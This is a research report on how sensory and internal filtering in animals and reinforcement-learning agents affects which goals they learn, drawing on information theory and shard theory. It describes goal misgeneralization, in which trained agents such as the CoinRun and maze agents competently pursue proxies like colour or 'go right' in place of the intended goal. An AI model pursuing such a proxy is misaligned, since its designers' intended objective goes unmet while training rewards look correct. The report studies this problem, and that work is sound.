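# How selective input filtering in brains bears on the goals AI agents learn

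## The question and the ideas it rests on

Brains discard most of the information that reaches the senses, and what gets through affects what an animal can learn to want. Artificial agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, also work from a filtered picture of their surroundings, but a human designer chooses much of the filter. Designers would like to know whether that choice affects the goal an agent learns to pursue, and whether they can predict the result.

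Suppose designers train a program to move through mazes on a screen by rewarding it whenever it reaches a yellow line. After enough practice, it heads straight for the line, even in new mazes. It may have learned to go to yellow things or to go to lines. The designers can't tell which from its training, because the target was always both, so either habit earned the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) offered such a program a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went for the gem. Designers who wanted it to seek lines would have got the wrong program even though the reward signal was correct.

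### States, observations, rewards and values

The maze agent learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number that rates the outcome, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, distinguishes between states and observations. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is the data the agent receives at that moment, which may leave things out. In the maze, the state includes the position of every wall and object. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes the observation as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 12,288 numbers in total. These numbers give colour almost directly, whereas a shape exists only as a pattern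 across several pixels. Colour and shape are both features, meaning properties by which situations can be told apart.

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Textbooks often write it as π(a | s), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. OpenAI warns that this notation is loose because the agent has no access to the state. Its action depends on the observation *o*, which is written π(a | o). An agent without memory must therefore treat two states alike if they produce the same observation, even if they lead to very different rewards.

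Reward is the number that rates each step. The yellow-line agent got 10 for reaching the line and nothing otherwise. Return is the sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Value is the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps to its policy. A junction three steps from the line gives no reward, but its value is high because reward usually follows. The agent has to estimate value from its observations, so the estimate can come to depend on any observed feature that correlated with reward, including yellow, which correlated with it exactly as well as the line shape did.

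Many learning rules correct these estimates with the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. When an outcome is better than expected, the action that led to it becomes more likely to be repeated. In *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017) describe the discovery that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry such a signal when reward exceeds expectation. This discovery did much to persuade neuroscientists that the theory describes animals as well as programs.

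OpenAI describes the agent's goal as maximizing its return. This fairly describes what training selects for, but an agent that seeks yellow things and one that seeks lines collect identical returns in training, so this definition of "goal" doesn't distinguish between them.

### What counts as a learned goal

In this report, a learned goal is what an agent competently pursues. The agent's choices show what that goal is when features that coincided in training are separated. A proxy is a feature that coincided with reward but was not what the designer meant to reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy in situations unlike those of training.

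The word "competently" excludes agents that reach objects by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested for competence by counting steps. In their small mazes, a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while a randomly moving one needed about 96. They also found that an agent on its way to one object accidentally stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of runs counts as a full preference for it.

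Langosco and colleagues formalize the idea by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in a new environment. The first is that the agent is optimizing some reward function R. Averaging over candidate functions, each weighted by its prior plausibility η(R), gives the path a probability p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R). The second is that the path comes from a "device", their term for a policy that nobody has optimized for anything, and a similar average gives p_dev(τ). If p_agt is larger on average but the agent collects little of the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralized its goal, and Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate rewards by how well they explain the path. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities for a small grid world, but in their larger games they relied on what the agent visibly pursued.

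Preferences also vary in strength. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained maze agents on pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded how often the agents chose each object first. They gave every object a score and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training rewarded the agents for reaching one target at a time and gave them no incentive to compare objects, so this consistency is some reason to say they have goals.

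The same test works on a rat in the dual-solution plus-maze. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces this maze back to the place-versus-response controversy of the 1940s and 1950s. The rat starts from the north arm of a cross and finds food in the west arm. It could be learning to turn right, or to go to a certain place in the room, and even weeks of correct runs can't show which. The experimenter then starts it from the south, where a right turn leads east, away from where the food was, so the rat's choice shows which it learned. Defining goals by choices works for both the rat and the maze program, even though neither can report its aims.

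A habitual right turn is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense, and researchers who study animal learning set a stricter standard. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* (Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues, 2018) counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends on the current value of the outcome and on the causal link between action and outcome. The researchers trained rats on two actions that earned two different foods, fed them one of the foods until they had had enough, and then let them choose between the actions with no food available. Normal rats favoured the action that had earned the food they had not just eaten. In other rats, the researchers inhibited the neurons running from prefrontal cortex to thalamus. These rats still picked that food when both foods were in front of them, but they performed the two actions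 about equally.

An agent's choices also fit more than one account of what goes on inside it. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran right. Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fit that behaviour, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "go right". Each separation of features settles one ambiguity and leaves others. No pattern of choices settles whether the agent has experiences, or whether it wants what it pursues.

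### Four places where filtering happens

An input filter is anything that determines which information reaches learning and choice. The earliest filter is the sensor. Cats are indifferent to sugar, though they taste amino acids and avoid bitter things. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found a likely genetic reason. Other mammals build their sweet receptor from two proteins, but the cat's gene for one of them is missing 247 base pairs and no longer yields a detectable protein. Six unrelated cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same deletion. In the maze, an equivalent filter arose by accident. The software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it on, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this erased line objects about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

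Selective attention acts later, giving some of the information that has already arrived more weight than the rest. Vartak and colleagues showed 16 people four icons at a time, two on each side of the screen, and had them learn by trial and error which of two buttons to press. A red triangle told them which side to attend to. One icon on the attended side and one on the ignored side predicted the correct button, equally well and equally often. In a later test, people pressed the right button for 96% of the attended icons but only 48% of the ignored ones, about what they would get by guessing. The artificial counterpart is the attention layer in a transformer, the network design behind current language models. It computes a weight for every piece of the input and combines the pieces according to those weights. Beyond this weighting, it may not have much in common with human attention.

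In gating, one signal controls whether another gets through. Hunger is a clear example. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) cites evidence that satiety dampens the brain's response to food. A task rule can also act as a gate. The paper describes monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of the same moving dots, depending on a cue, and whose prefrontal responses to identical dots differed with the task. The long short-term memory network, an older program design for handling sequences, has gates that compute numbers between 0 and 1 and multiply incoming signals by them, so that a 0 shuts a signal out. Gating and attention are not sharply separate, since the red triangle in the icon experiment is also a task cue. The term "gating" adds the question of which other signal opens and closes the channel.

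The last filter is the limited capacity of the internal code. The human eye has more than a hundred million light receptors, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to compress what it sends. A designer can impose a comparable limit, called an information bottleneck, by routing everything through a narrow layer of the network or by adding a training penalty for each bit the code carries. The information that survives depends on the inputs and on what the training rewards, so this is the hardest of these filters to use for removing a specific feature, such as yellow or lines.

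### Three claims and what would count against them

It is easy to confuse three separate claims, which range from "filters matter" to "a designer can set the goal by setting the filter". Evidence for the weakest does little to support the strongest.

The weakest claim is that filters limit which goals are possible. An agent cannot pursue a feature if nothing it receives varies with that feature. On a black background, a yellow line shows up only in the red and green channels, so an agent that receives only the blue channel could find the line only by wandering. This claim is close to a truism. An agent that reliably chose by a feature after its designer had removed every trace of that feature from its input would refute it, but nobody expects to find such an agent.

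In practice, an animal that lacks one sensor may still get the same information through another. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* reviews experiments on mice that lack one of the two sweet-receptor genes. These mice show no preference for artificial sweeteners, but they still prefer sugar, though more weakly than normal mice and mainly at high concentrations in tests lasting a day or two. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* attributes such a preference to a separate pathway that detects sugar in the intestine. The finding also complicates the story about cats, because losing the receptor did not make mice indifferent to sugar.

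A stronger claim is that filters influence which goal an agent learns when several fit its training equally well. Here both yellow and line shape reach the agent, and the filter makes one of them easier to learn. To test this, researchers can change only the filter, keep the rewards and how the features occur together fixed, and compare the agents' choices after training. If the choices stay the same, the claim fails for that filter. To support the claim, they must change by more than chance would produce. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its training mazes, could change an agent's preference, so comparing one agent with another proves very little.

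Experiments on rats offer some early support. Goodman reports that rats in the plus-maze tend to go to the old place when the room is full of visual landmarks, and to repeat the old turn when it is bare. Longer training and stress also make rats more likely to repeat the turn, so the available inputs are one influence among several. The psychologist Frank Restle, reviewing the controversy over place and response learning at its end, concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and that a cue's importance depends on the amount of relevant stimulation and on the animal's senses.

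The icon experiment also supports the claim, though less strongly for learning about value. When Vartak and colleagues later had the same people search for individual icons, they were faster to find icons that had earned more points. This was true even of icons they had ignored throughout training, though the effect was weaker. Attention had therefore blocked the link between icon and button but only weakened the link between icon and reward. Vartak and colleagues also acknowledge other studies which find that people do learn about things they do not attend to.

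The most demanding claim is that someone can forecast the agent's choice before seeing it outside its training. Brown and Young pose this as a well-defined problem of predicting, from an agent's training history alone, how often it will pick each of two objects. The claim could fail even if filters reliably influence choices, because they might do so in directions that nobody foresees. It would count against the claim if forecasts did no better than a crude rule, such as "it will pursue whatever last earned it reward", or worked only for the kind of agent used to fit them. A rule of thumb about features already looks unpromising, because the agent with the red line and yellow gem generalized by colour while Brown and Young's agents relied on shape.

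### Influence in the other direction

Goals also set filters, the reverse of the influence described so far, and Molinaro and Collins focus their review on this direction. In one experiment they describe, people imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several cortical areas tracked how useful an object was for the current aim more than what the object was. Learned value can also redirect attention, even against a person's interest. In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013) taught people that two colours brought different amounts of reward, then had them search for shapes while the same colours appeared as distractors. The colours still drew attention, most strongly when recent and expected rewards were both high.

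Attention and learned value can influence each other within a single task. *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) found that attention confined learning to some dimensions of a stimulus, and that the learned values of features in turn shifted attention. So a study that finds only that people attend to what they value doesn't show which came first. The icon experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters controlled what people attended to before any icon had acquired a value.

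In programs, cause and effect are easier to separate at the sensor than inside the network. If a designer fixes the image size before training begins, the agent's goal did not cause it. But training adjusts the attention weights and gates inside the network along with everything else. If a trained agent weights colour heavily, that may be why it came to seek yellow, or it may be a result of seeking yellow. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to set the weights from outside or measure them as they change during training.

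## Theory: what a limited code keeps

Of the four kinds of filter, the limited capacity of an internal code has the best-developed mathematics. Information theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s and 1950s to design communication systems, gives exact answers about how much a limited code can keep. To determine what the code should keep, someone must separately specify what counts as a mistake.

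### Measuring information

A code is a rule that assigns an internal signal Z to each input X. The signal might be the firing of a neuron or the activity of a layer in a network. The rule may involve chance, so its general form is p(z | x), the probability of signal z given input x.

An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average over the possible events, and it is highest when they are equally likely. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, illustrates this with written English. If the 26 letters and the space were equally common and independent of each other, each would carry about 4.8 bits. Because E is much more common than Z, the average is at most 4.0. Neighbouring letters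 are also related, since H often follows T. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, took this into account and estimated about 1.4 bits per letter. Roughly 70% of the capacity of written English is therefore redundant. Atick stresses that the measure does not depend on meaning, so a rare but trivial event carries more information than a common but vital one.

Mutual information is the number of bits that a signal conveys about an input: I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z). H(X) is the input's entropy, and H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about the input that remains after the signal is known. Four equally likely objects have an entropy of 2 bits. A signal that narrows the four down to two leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it conveys 1 bit. This is true however the code pairs the objects, so two codes can carry the same amount of information but share none of it.

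### Efficient coding, from Barlow to the fly's eye

*Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961) suggested three functions for the relay stations along sensory nerves. They might detect "passwords", stimuli with a special significance for the animal. They might act as filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust, a form of gating. Or they might recode messages to remove redundancy.

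Barlow based the password idea on frog behavior. A small moving object makes a frog turn, hop and snap, while a large one overhead may send it diving for cover. Barlow cites tests from 1903 in which Yerkes found no evidence that frogs distinguish shapes or learn new visual reactions. Passwords and adjustable filters discard most incoming information, whereas redundancy reduction keeps nearly all of it and saves nerve impulses by using the fewest for the most common messages. Barlow compared this to a morning newspaper that doesn't report last night's sunset, since readers will assume the sun set. Redundancy reduction became the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory systems make the best use of limited capacity, given the statistics of their inputs.

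The limits are severe. Human hearing covers more than 120 decibels, a millionfold range of sound pressure, but *Adaptation in auditory processing* (Willmore and King, 2022) puts the range of the auditory nerve's population code at 30 to 40 decibels. Atick cites estimates that people can process about 40 to 50 bits of visual information per second, while the light receptors collect more than 5 million.

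Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, found neurons that seemed to fit the hypothesis closely. The large monopolar cells in a blowfly's eye respond to contrast, meaning how much brighter or darker a spot is than the average around it. They have only a few distinguishable response levels. A cell that is too sensitive gives its maximum response to many contrasts, and one that is not sensitive enough hardly uses its upper levels. If noise is negligible, the cell conveys the most information when it uses every level equally often.

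Atick shows how this condition fixes the response curve. Let P(c) be the probability density of contrast c in the fly's surroundings and g(c) the cell's response. To use all levels equally, the response must climb fastest where contrasts are commonest, so its slope must be proportional to P(c). Adding up the slope from the lowest contrast, −1, gives

g(c) = g_max ∫₋₁ᶜ P(c′) dc′.

A cell's response to a contrast, as a fraction of its maximum response, should equal the fraction of natural contrasts that are lower. Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then recorded the cells' responses to sudden brightening and dimming. The measured curve nearly matched the predicted one.

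The result stood for decades as evidence that the cells maximize information. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed the same data and found a better explanation. They calculated the best response curve under several penalties for misjudging contrast. The curve that minimizes the average square root of the misjudgement fit the measured responses with a root-mean-square error of 0.015, compared with 0.051 for the information-maximizing curve. Maximizing information ignores the size of a misjudgement. The better-fitting curve uses the extreme response levels less often, because misjudgements are largest there. The evidence is limited because the comparison uses ten points read off a published graph and the researchers picked the best-fitting penalty from a range.

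### The most informative code and the most rewarding one

Park and Pillow use a multiple-choice exam to show that having more information doesn't guarantee a higher score. One student can always rule out two of the four answers but has to guess between the others, which gives 1 bit of information per question and a score of 50%. Another student picks the right answer 80% of the time but, when wrong, has no idea which of the other three is right. This student scores 80% with slightly less information, 0.96 bits per question.

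A code can even maximize information by ignoring a feature. In another of their examples, an animal is uncertain about two independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 10. One code cuts the first standard deviation to 1 and leaves the second at 10, while another cuts both to 5. For bell-shaped distributions, the remaining entropy depends on the product of the two standard deviations. The first code conveys more information because its product is 10, compared with 25 for the second. But the first code would be useless to an animal whose food depended on the second quantity.

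Some errors also lose more reward than others. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* gives the example of an animal choosing between fruit trees. The animal loses little fruit by picking the worse of two similar trees, but a lot by picking a bare tree over a full one. The code that yields the most fruit therefore differs from the one that leads to the fewest wrong choices. Schaffner and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, explain that a reward-maximizing code moves some precision from common stimuli to rare ones, where mistakes are infrequent but can lose a lot of reward. Researchers have tested reward-based coding in people and mice.

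According to Park and Pillow, the code that Schaffner and colleagues derived for maximizing reward corresponds to the square-root penalty that best fits the fly's cells. This suggests that the cells evolved to serve reward but doesn't establish it, because, as Park and Pillow point out, different combinations of penalty and capacity limit can produce the same code. Inferring an objective from a neuron's responses is therefore ambiguous in the same way as inferring a goal from an agent's choices.

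### Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory makes the trade-off between bits and mistakes explicit. Its distortion function d(x, z) is the penalty for representing input x by signal z. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits with which a code can keep the average penalty at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X;Z), subject to E[d(X,Z)] ≤ D,

where E stands for the average and the minimum runs over all possible codes p(z | x). Tolerating more distortion never requires more bits. To find the best code, one can minimize I(X;Z) + β E[d(X,Z)], where the number β ≥ 0 sets how heavily distortion counts against bits. The solution has the form p(z | x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β d(x, z)). An input is thus likeliest to get a signal that is already in frequent use and causes little distortion. As β rises, expensive confusions become rare sooner than cheap ones.

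Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, applied this to organisms. An animal that confuses a tiger with a bush may die, but it can safely use one internal signal for tigers and lions. Their model penalizes perception as well as mistakes. They drew the penalties for confusing one state of the world with another at random and increased the number of states. If the organism had to keep its average penalty below the smallest penalty for any confusion, the number of bits it needed kept growing with the logarithm of the number of states. If it could tolerate a higher average penalty, the number of bits levelled off even as the number of states kept growing. An animal that can tolerate some errors can therefore ignore most of what distinguishes one situation from another.

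A limit on bits may not be the right limit for a real sense organ. Park and Pillow show that minimizing distortion under a suitable bit limit gives the same code as rate-distortion theory, but they see no general reason why biology should limit mutual information rather than, say, energy use or firing rate.

Choosing the distortion function is a harder problem. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argue that this choice determines which features count as relevant, so an arbitrary distortion function amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection". They replaced the function with a second variable, Y, which the code should be informative about, and proposed minimizing

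L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

Here X is the input and Z is the signal the code assigns to it. I(X;Z) is the number of bits the signal carries about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number it carries about Y. The weight β sets how many bits about the input one bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best code gives every input the same signal, and as β grows the code keeps finer detail.

If X is recorded speech, the code keeps the words when Y is the transcript and the qualities of the voice when Y is the speaker's identity. The recordings and the formula are the same in both cases, so only the choice of Y explains the difference. The method's user must also know, or estimate from examples, how X and Y occur together. The code Z cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

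### Four objects and one bit

A small example connects these formulas to learned goals. On each trial, an agent meets a red or blue object shaped like a cross or a ring, with all four combinations equally likely. Approaching a cross gives a reward of +1, approaching a ring gives −1, and staying away gives 0. Identifying both color and shape takes 2 bits, but the agent's input channel carries only 1.

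If the channel carries shape, the agent can approach crosses, which make up half the trials, and avoid rings, earning an average of 0.5 per trial. If it carries colour instead, the agent earns an average of 0 whichever colours it approaches, because half the objects of each colour are crosses and half are rings.

Both codes convey 1 bit about the object, so maximizing I(X;Z) favours neither. If Y is the payoff for approaching, the bottleneck objective favours the shape code whenever β is above 0, because L is 1 − β for shape and 1 for colour, and lower is better. An agent that receives only colour cannot learn to seek crosses here, whatever its learning rule, which illustrates the weakest of the three claims.

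Now suppose that training includes only red crosses and blue rings. The two codes sort these objects identically, so both earn 0.5 and both have L = 1 − β. They differ only on red rings and blue crosses, which have probability zero in training and so contribute nothing to the averages in the formula. Minimizing L therefore doesn't determine how the code treats them. If the designer later presents only red rings and blue crosses, in equal numbers, an agent that seeks crosses will earn 0.5 per trial, while one that seeks red things will lose 0.5.

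In an intermediate case, half the objects are red, 95% of the red ones are crosses and 95% of the blue ones are rings. An agent with the colour code approaches red objects and earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on half the trials, or 0.45 overall.

| Objects in training | Reward with shape code | Reward with colour code | Bits about shape in colour code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape independent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
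| Red predicts cross 95% of the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape always coincide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

More generally, if red predicts cross with probability q, and blue predicts ring equally well, the shape code yields 1 − q more reward per trial than the colour code. At 95%, the advantage is 0.05. Encoding shape might take more energy, processing or training than encoding colour. If that extra burden, measured in the same units as reward, exceeds 0.05 per trial, the colour code does better overall. A difference is plausible for the maze agents, whose images give colour more directly than shape, though its size is unknown.

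The bottleneck objective alone does not reflect this difference, because both codes use 1 bit. In the 95% case, its value is 1 − β for shape and about 1 − 0.71β for colour. Lower values are better, so shape still scores better for every β above 0. Any advantage for colour has to come from its salience, meaning how readily the learner picks up a feature, apart from how well that feature predicts reward. Tightening a limit on bits is therefore not guaranteed to remove colour rather than shape, and experiments on trained agents with bottlenecks are needed to show what happens in practice.

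### Agents that decide what to learn

The codes described so far compress what an agent observes. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) uses the same mathematics to limit what an agent tries to find out about its environment. It studies problems like a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, where the agent learns about a machine by playing it. With many machines, finding the best one may take too long, and a good one may be enough.

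If each of 1,024 machines is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best takes 10 bits of information. If the agent will settle for a random member of the best 64, its target involves only 4 bits, since log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 64 = 10 − 6.

In earlier work, the designer had to define "good enough" by hand. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent calculates its own target action Ã by minimizing

I(ℰ;Ã) + β E[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²],

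given everything it has observed. ℰ is the unknown environment, A* is the best action and r is an action's average reward. The first term is the number of bits about the environment that the agent needs to identify its target, and the second penalizes lost reward. The designer sets only β. With a low β, the agent settles for something easy to learn, and as β grows its target approaches the best action.

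The agent repeats the calculation in every period, because each result changes what it believes about the environment. It then chooses an action using a variant of Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the agent's current beliefs. Arumugam and Van Roy proved an upper limit on the agent's expected loss of reward. In some of their simulations, the agent also identified the best policy more effectively than ordinary Thompson sampling did.

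Their analysis excludes environments where actions have delayed consequences, so it doesn't cover mazes. According to *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy later changed how their agent samples actions to account for both the reward it expects to lose and the information it expects to gain. *Adapting the Exploration Rate* itself builds related information measures into the training of deep networks, for both simple and complicated environments. In *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy moved from asking which action an agent should learn to asking which model of its environment it should learn. Park and Pillow's 2026 framework generalizes the sensory side of the theory by allowing any penalty on what a code leaves uncertain.

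Choosing what to learn in this way does not protect against proxies. Arumugam and Van Roy's formula measures distortion as lost reward, and an agent that relies on a proxy loses no reward if the proxy matches the intended feature perfectly during training.

### Whether a filter can do more than inherit a goal

Calculating any reward-based code in this theory requires an objective first. Marzen and DeDeo have to assign a penalty to each confusion, Tishby and colleagues have to choose the relevant variable Y, and Arumugam and Van Roy need the reward function. A sceptic can therefore object that the argument is circular, because a filter that designers derive from a goal already reflects that goal, and it is no surprise when the resulting agent pursues it. Park and Pillow acknowledge a version of this limit, saying that their theory cannot determine which loss the nervous system minimizes and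 that the problem and the environment should dictate it.

Maximizing information requires no reward, but it is still an objective, so it may not avoid the circle. Park and Pillow find no justification for treating it as the default when the true objective is unknown. It can also discard the information an animal needs, as the exam and the lopsided code show.

The objection is correct about the reward signal. The four-object example doesn't explain why crosses are rewarded, and no choice of channel would change that. But when the rewards fit more than one goal, the filter can determine which one the agent learns. With only red crosses and blue rings in training, the same rewards fit an agent that seeks crosses and an agent that seeks red things. If the channel carries only colour, the agent can learn only to seek red things.

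A filter can also have been shaped by a different objective from the one an animal or program is now learning to meet. If Barlow's password idea is right about frogs, evolution fitted their eyes to catching prey and escaping predators. A frog rewarded for choosing crosses over rings would then have to learn the task through a filter unrelated to that reward. Yerkes's failure to find shape discrimination suggests that the frog would do badly.

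Barlow's redundancy hypothesis suggests how a code built only from the statistics of its input, without regard to reward, could influence which proxy an animal learns. An animal must learn which sensory signals go with reward, and with millions of nerve fibres it cannot check every combination. A redundancy-reducing code sorts messages by how often they occur, which would shorten the search. Barlow suggested that a rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the cue to the correct turn among patterns that also occur about once a day. If red things were common outside the maze and crosses were not, such a rat would try crosses first, even if both predicted food equally well inside the maze. This account of how brains might search is speculative.

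So the circularity objection doesn't rule out filters influencing which of several equally rewarded goals an agent learns. Predicting which goal it will learn is harder. For the four objects, we would need to know how much more difficult it is for that particular learner to encode shape than colour, and we can't find that by counting bits.

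## Theory: how reward attaches to what an agent represents

To predict whether an agent will come to seek red things or crosses, we also need an account of how a reward at one moment changes what the agent pursues later. AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, Steven Byrnes, and Beren Millidge have proposed such accounts. They wrote mainly about how people acquire values, and mostly in online essays, so they offer mechanisms and arguments more than measurements.

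### Sharing credit between features

Learning from reward prediction errors already gives a filter some influence. Suppose an agent estimates value by adding up two signals, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Here x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the colour and shape signals, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that start at zero. After receiving a reward r, the agent changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = α xᵢ (r − V),

where α is a small learning rate and r − V is the prediction error. The stronger signal gets the larger change. If colour and shape always appear together and the reward is always 1, learning stops when V reaches 1. By then colour contributes x₁²/(x₁² + x₂²) of the estimate and shape contributes the rest.

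When the signals are equally strong, each contributes half. If a designer halves the strength of the shape signal, shape's share drops to a fifth. The agent will then value an object with only the rewarded colour at 0.8 and one with only the rewarded shape at 0.2, although the rewards have not changed.

What the agent learns also depends on when each signal becomes available. If the shape signal is missing at first, the agent learns to predict the reward from colour alone. Restoring the shape signal later changes nothing, because the prediction error is already zero and neither weight moves. Psychologists call this blocking. It lasts only while colour predicts reward as well as shape does. If training sometimes separates the two, errors return and the agent learns to rely on the better predictor.

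Brains and deep networks have to build features such as colour and shape, because they don't start with neat signals for them. The accounts differ over where those features come from and what supplies the reward.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. An overview, *Shard Theory*, describes it as a research programme on how the values of reinforcement learners, both people and programs, depend on the schedule of rewards they received.

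According to Turner, the genome can wire a reward circuit to the nerve cells that leave the retina because their location is predictable, so an innate detector for cute faces is possible. It can't wire one to the concept of death, because that concept forms during life in neurons that no gene could specify in advance. Shard theory therefore assumes that the cortex starts out "locally" random and learns its concepts from experience, largely by predicting its own inputs. It also assumes that the innate reward circuits are fairly simple, and that reward strengthens the thoughts and mental routines that led to it, so they recur in similar situations.

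If this is right, values form around whatever the learner was already representing. For example, a baby who tastes juice becomes more likely to repeat what it was just doing, such as reaching for the pouch in front of it. Later rewards strengthen crawling towards the pouch, and then working out where the pouch might be. Turner and Pope call the result a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. They think a person has many shards and no single master goal.

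*The heritability of human values* disputes the first assumption. It cites genetic studies from the Human Connectome Project, a brain-mapping effort, that found heritable structure and function in every brain area. A reply to this critique emphasizes the word "locally". Genes may lay out the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which biases each region towards certain kinds of pattern, but the region still has to learn the patterns. The reply is reasonable, but the innate wiring it concedes is itself an input filter, because it determines which signals reach which region. Two animals with different wiring could therefore acquire different values even if they had the same rewards and surroundings.

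Critics also object to the claim that values depend heavily on the order of experiences and only a little on the learner's architecture. They point out that a dog raised like a child would not end up with a child's values. Defenders answer that the dog would have different abilities and find different things rewarding, and that architecture matters little only when these are the same. This answers the objection but narrows the claim, since sense organs and brain wiring affect both what a learner can do and what it finds rewarding.

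### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

An essay in the magazine Asterisk sets out Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies rewards and other training signals. It also has its own crude senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, responds to motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Innate preferences, such as those of newly hatched chicks, could work through a route like this.

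Byrnes must then explain how the innate steering system can reward or punish thoughts about things it cannot represent. For example, a person can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, although nothing in the brainstem stands for "scientist". Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each of which learns to predict one of the steering system's responses, such as crying or goosebumps. An assessor starts with inputs from many learned patterns and keeps those that improve its predictions. If a child often cries after falling, just the thought of falling eventually makes the assessor predict crying, and the steering system can react to that prediction. A learned concept can thus become motivating without the steering system having access to its meaning.

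Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the training signal arrives gets the credit. Each assessor can credit only patterns in its own inputs, so one that receives only visual inputs can credit only visual patterns. This might explain why rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes sickness, but don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with sickness. The taste can come hours before the sickness. Byrnes cites evidence that taste neurons in the insular cortex stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire, which could allow a late signal to credit the taste.

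The evidence for the larger theory is indirect. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if evolution had put elaborate machinery there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the tutor's song, but the error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. These findings support the idea of many specialized training signals but don't show that Thought Assessors exist, and the essay calls the theory far from validated in its details.

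Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree less than their different vocabularies suggest. Turner says shard theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes's picture of the brain, and Byrnes more or less accepts that genes can specify only rewards, learning rules and a few reactions. But Byrnes expects the innate signals to be more numerous and more specialized than the shard theorists do.

### Millidge on culture and language

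Millidge holds that human values are mainly concepts that people absorb from language and culture. The cortex learns to predict what a person sees, hears and reads, and its model places concepts that often occur together close to each other. Reward attaches to some concepts, and good or bad feeling then spreads to nearby ones. Someone who keeps hearing a favoured political position alongside an unrelated one may come to favour both. Severe hunger and cold still dominate. Millidge argues that strong rewards are rare in people whose basic needs are met, so learned ideas about what one should do have more influence.

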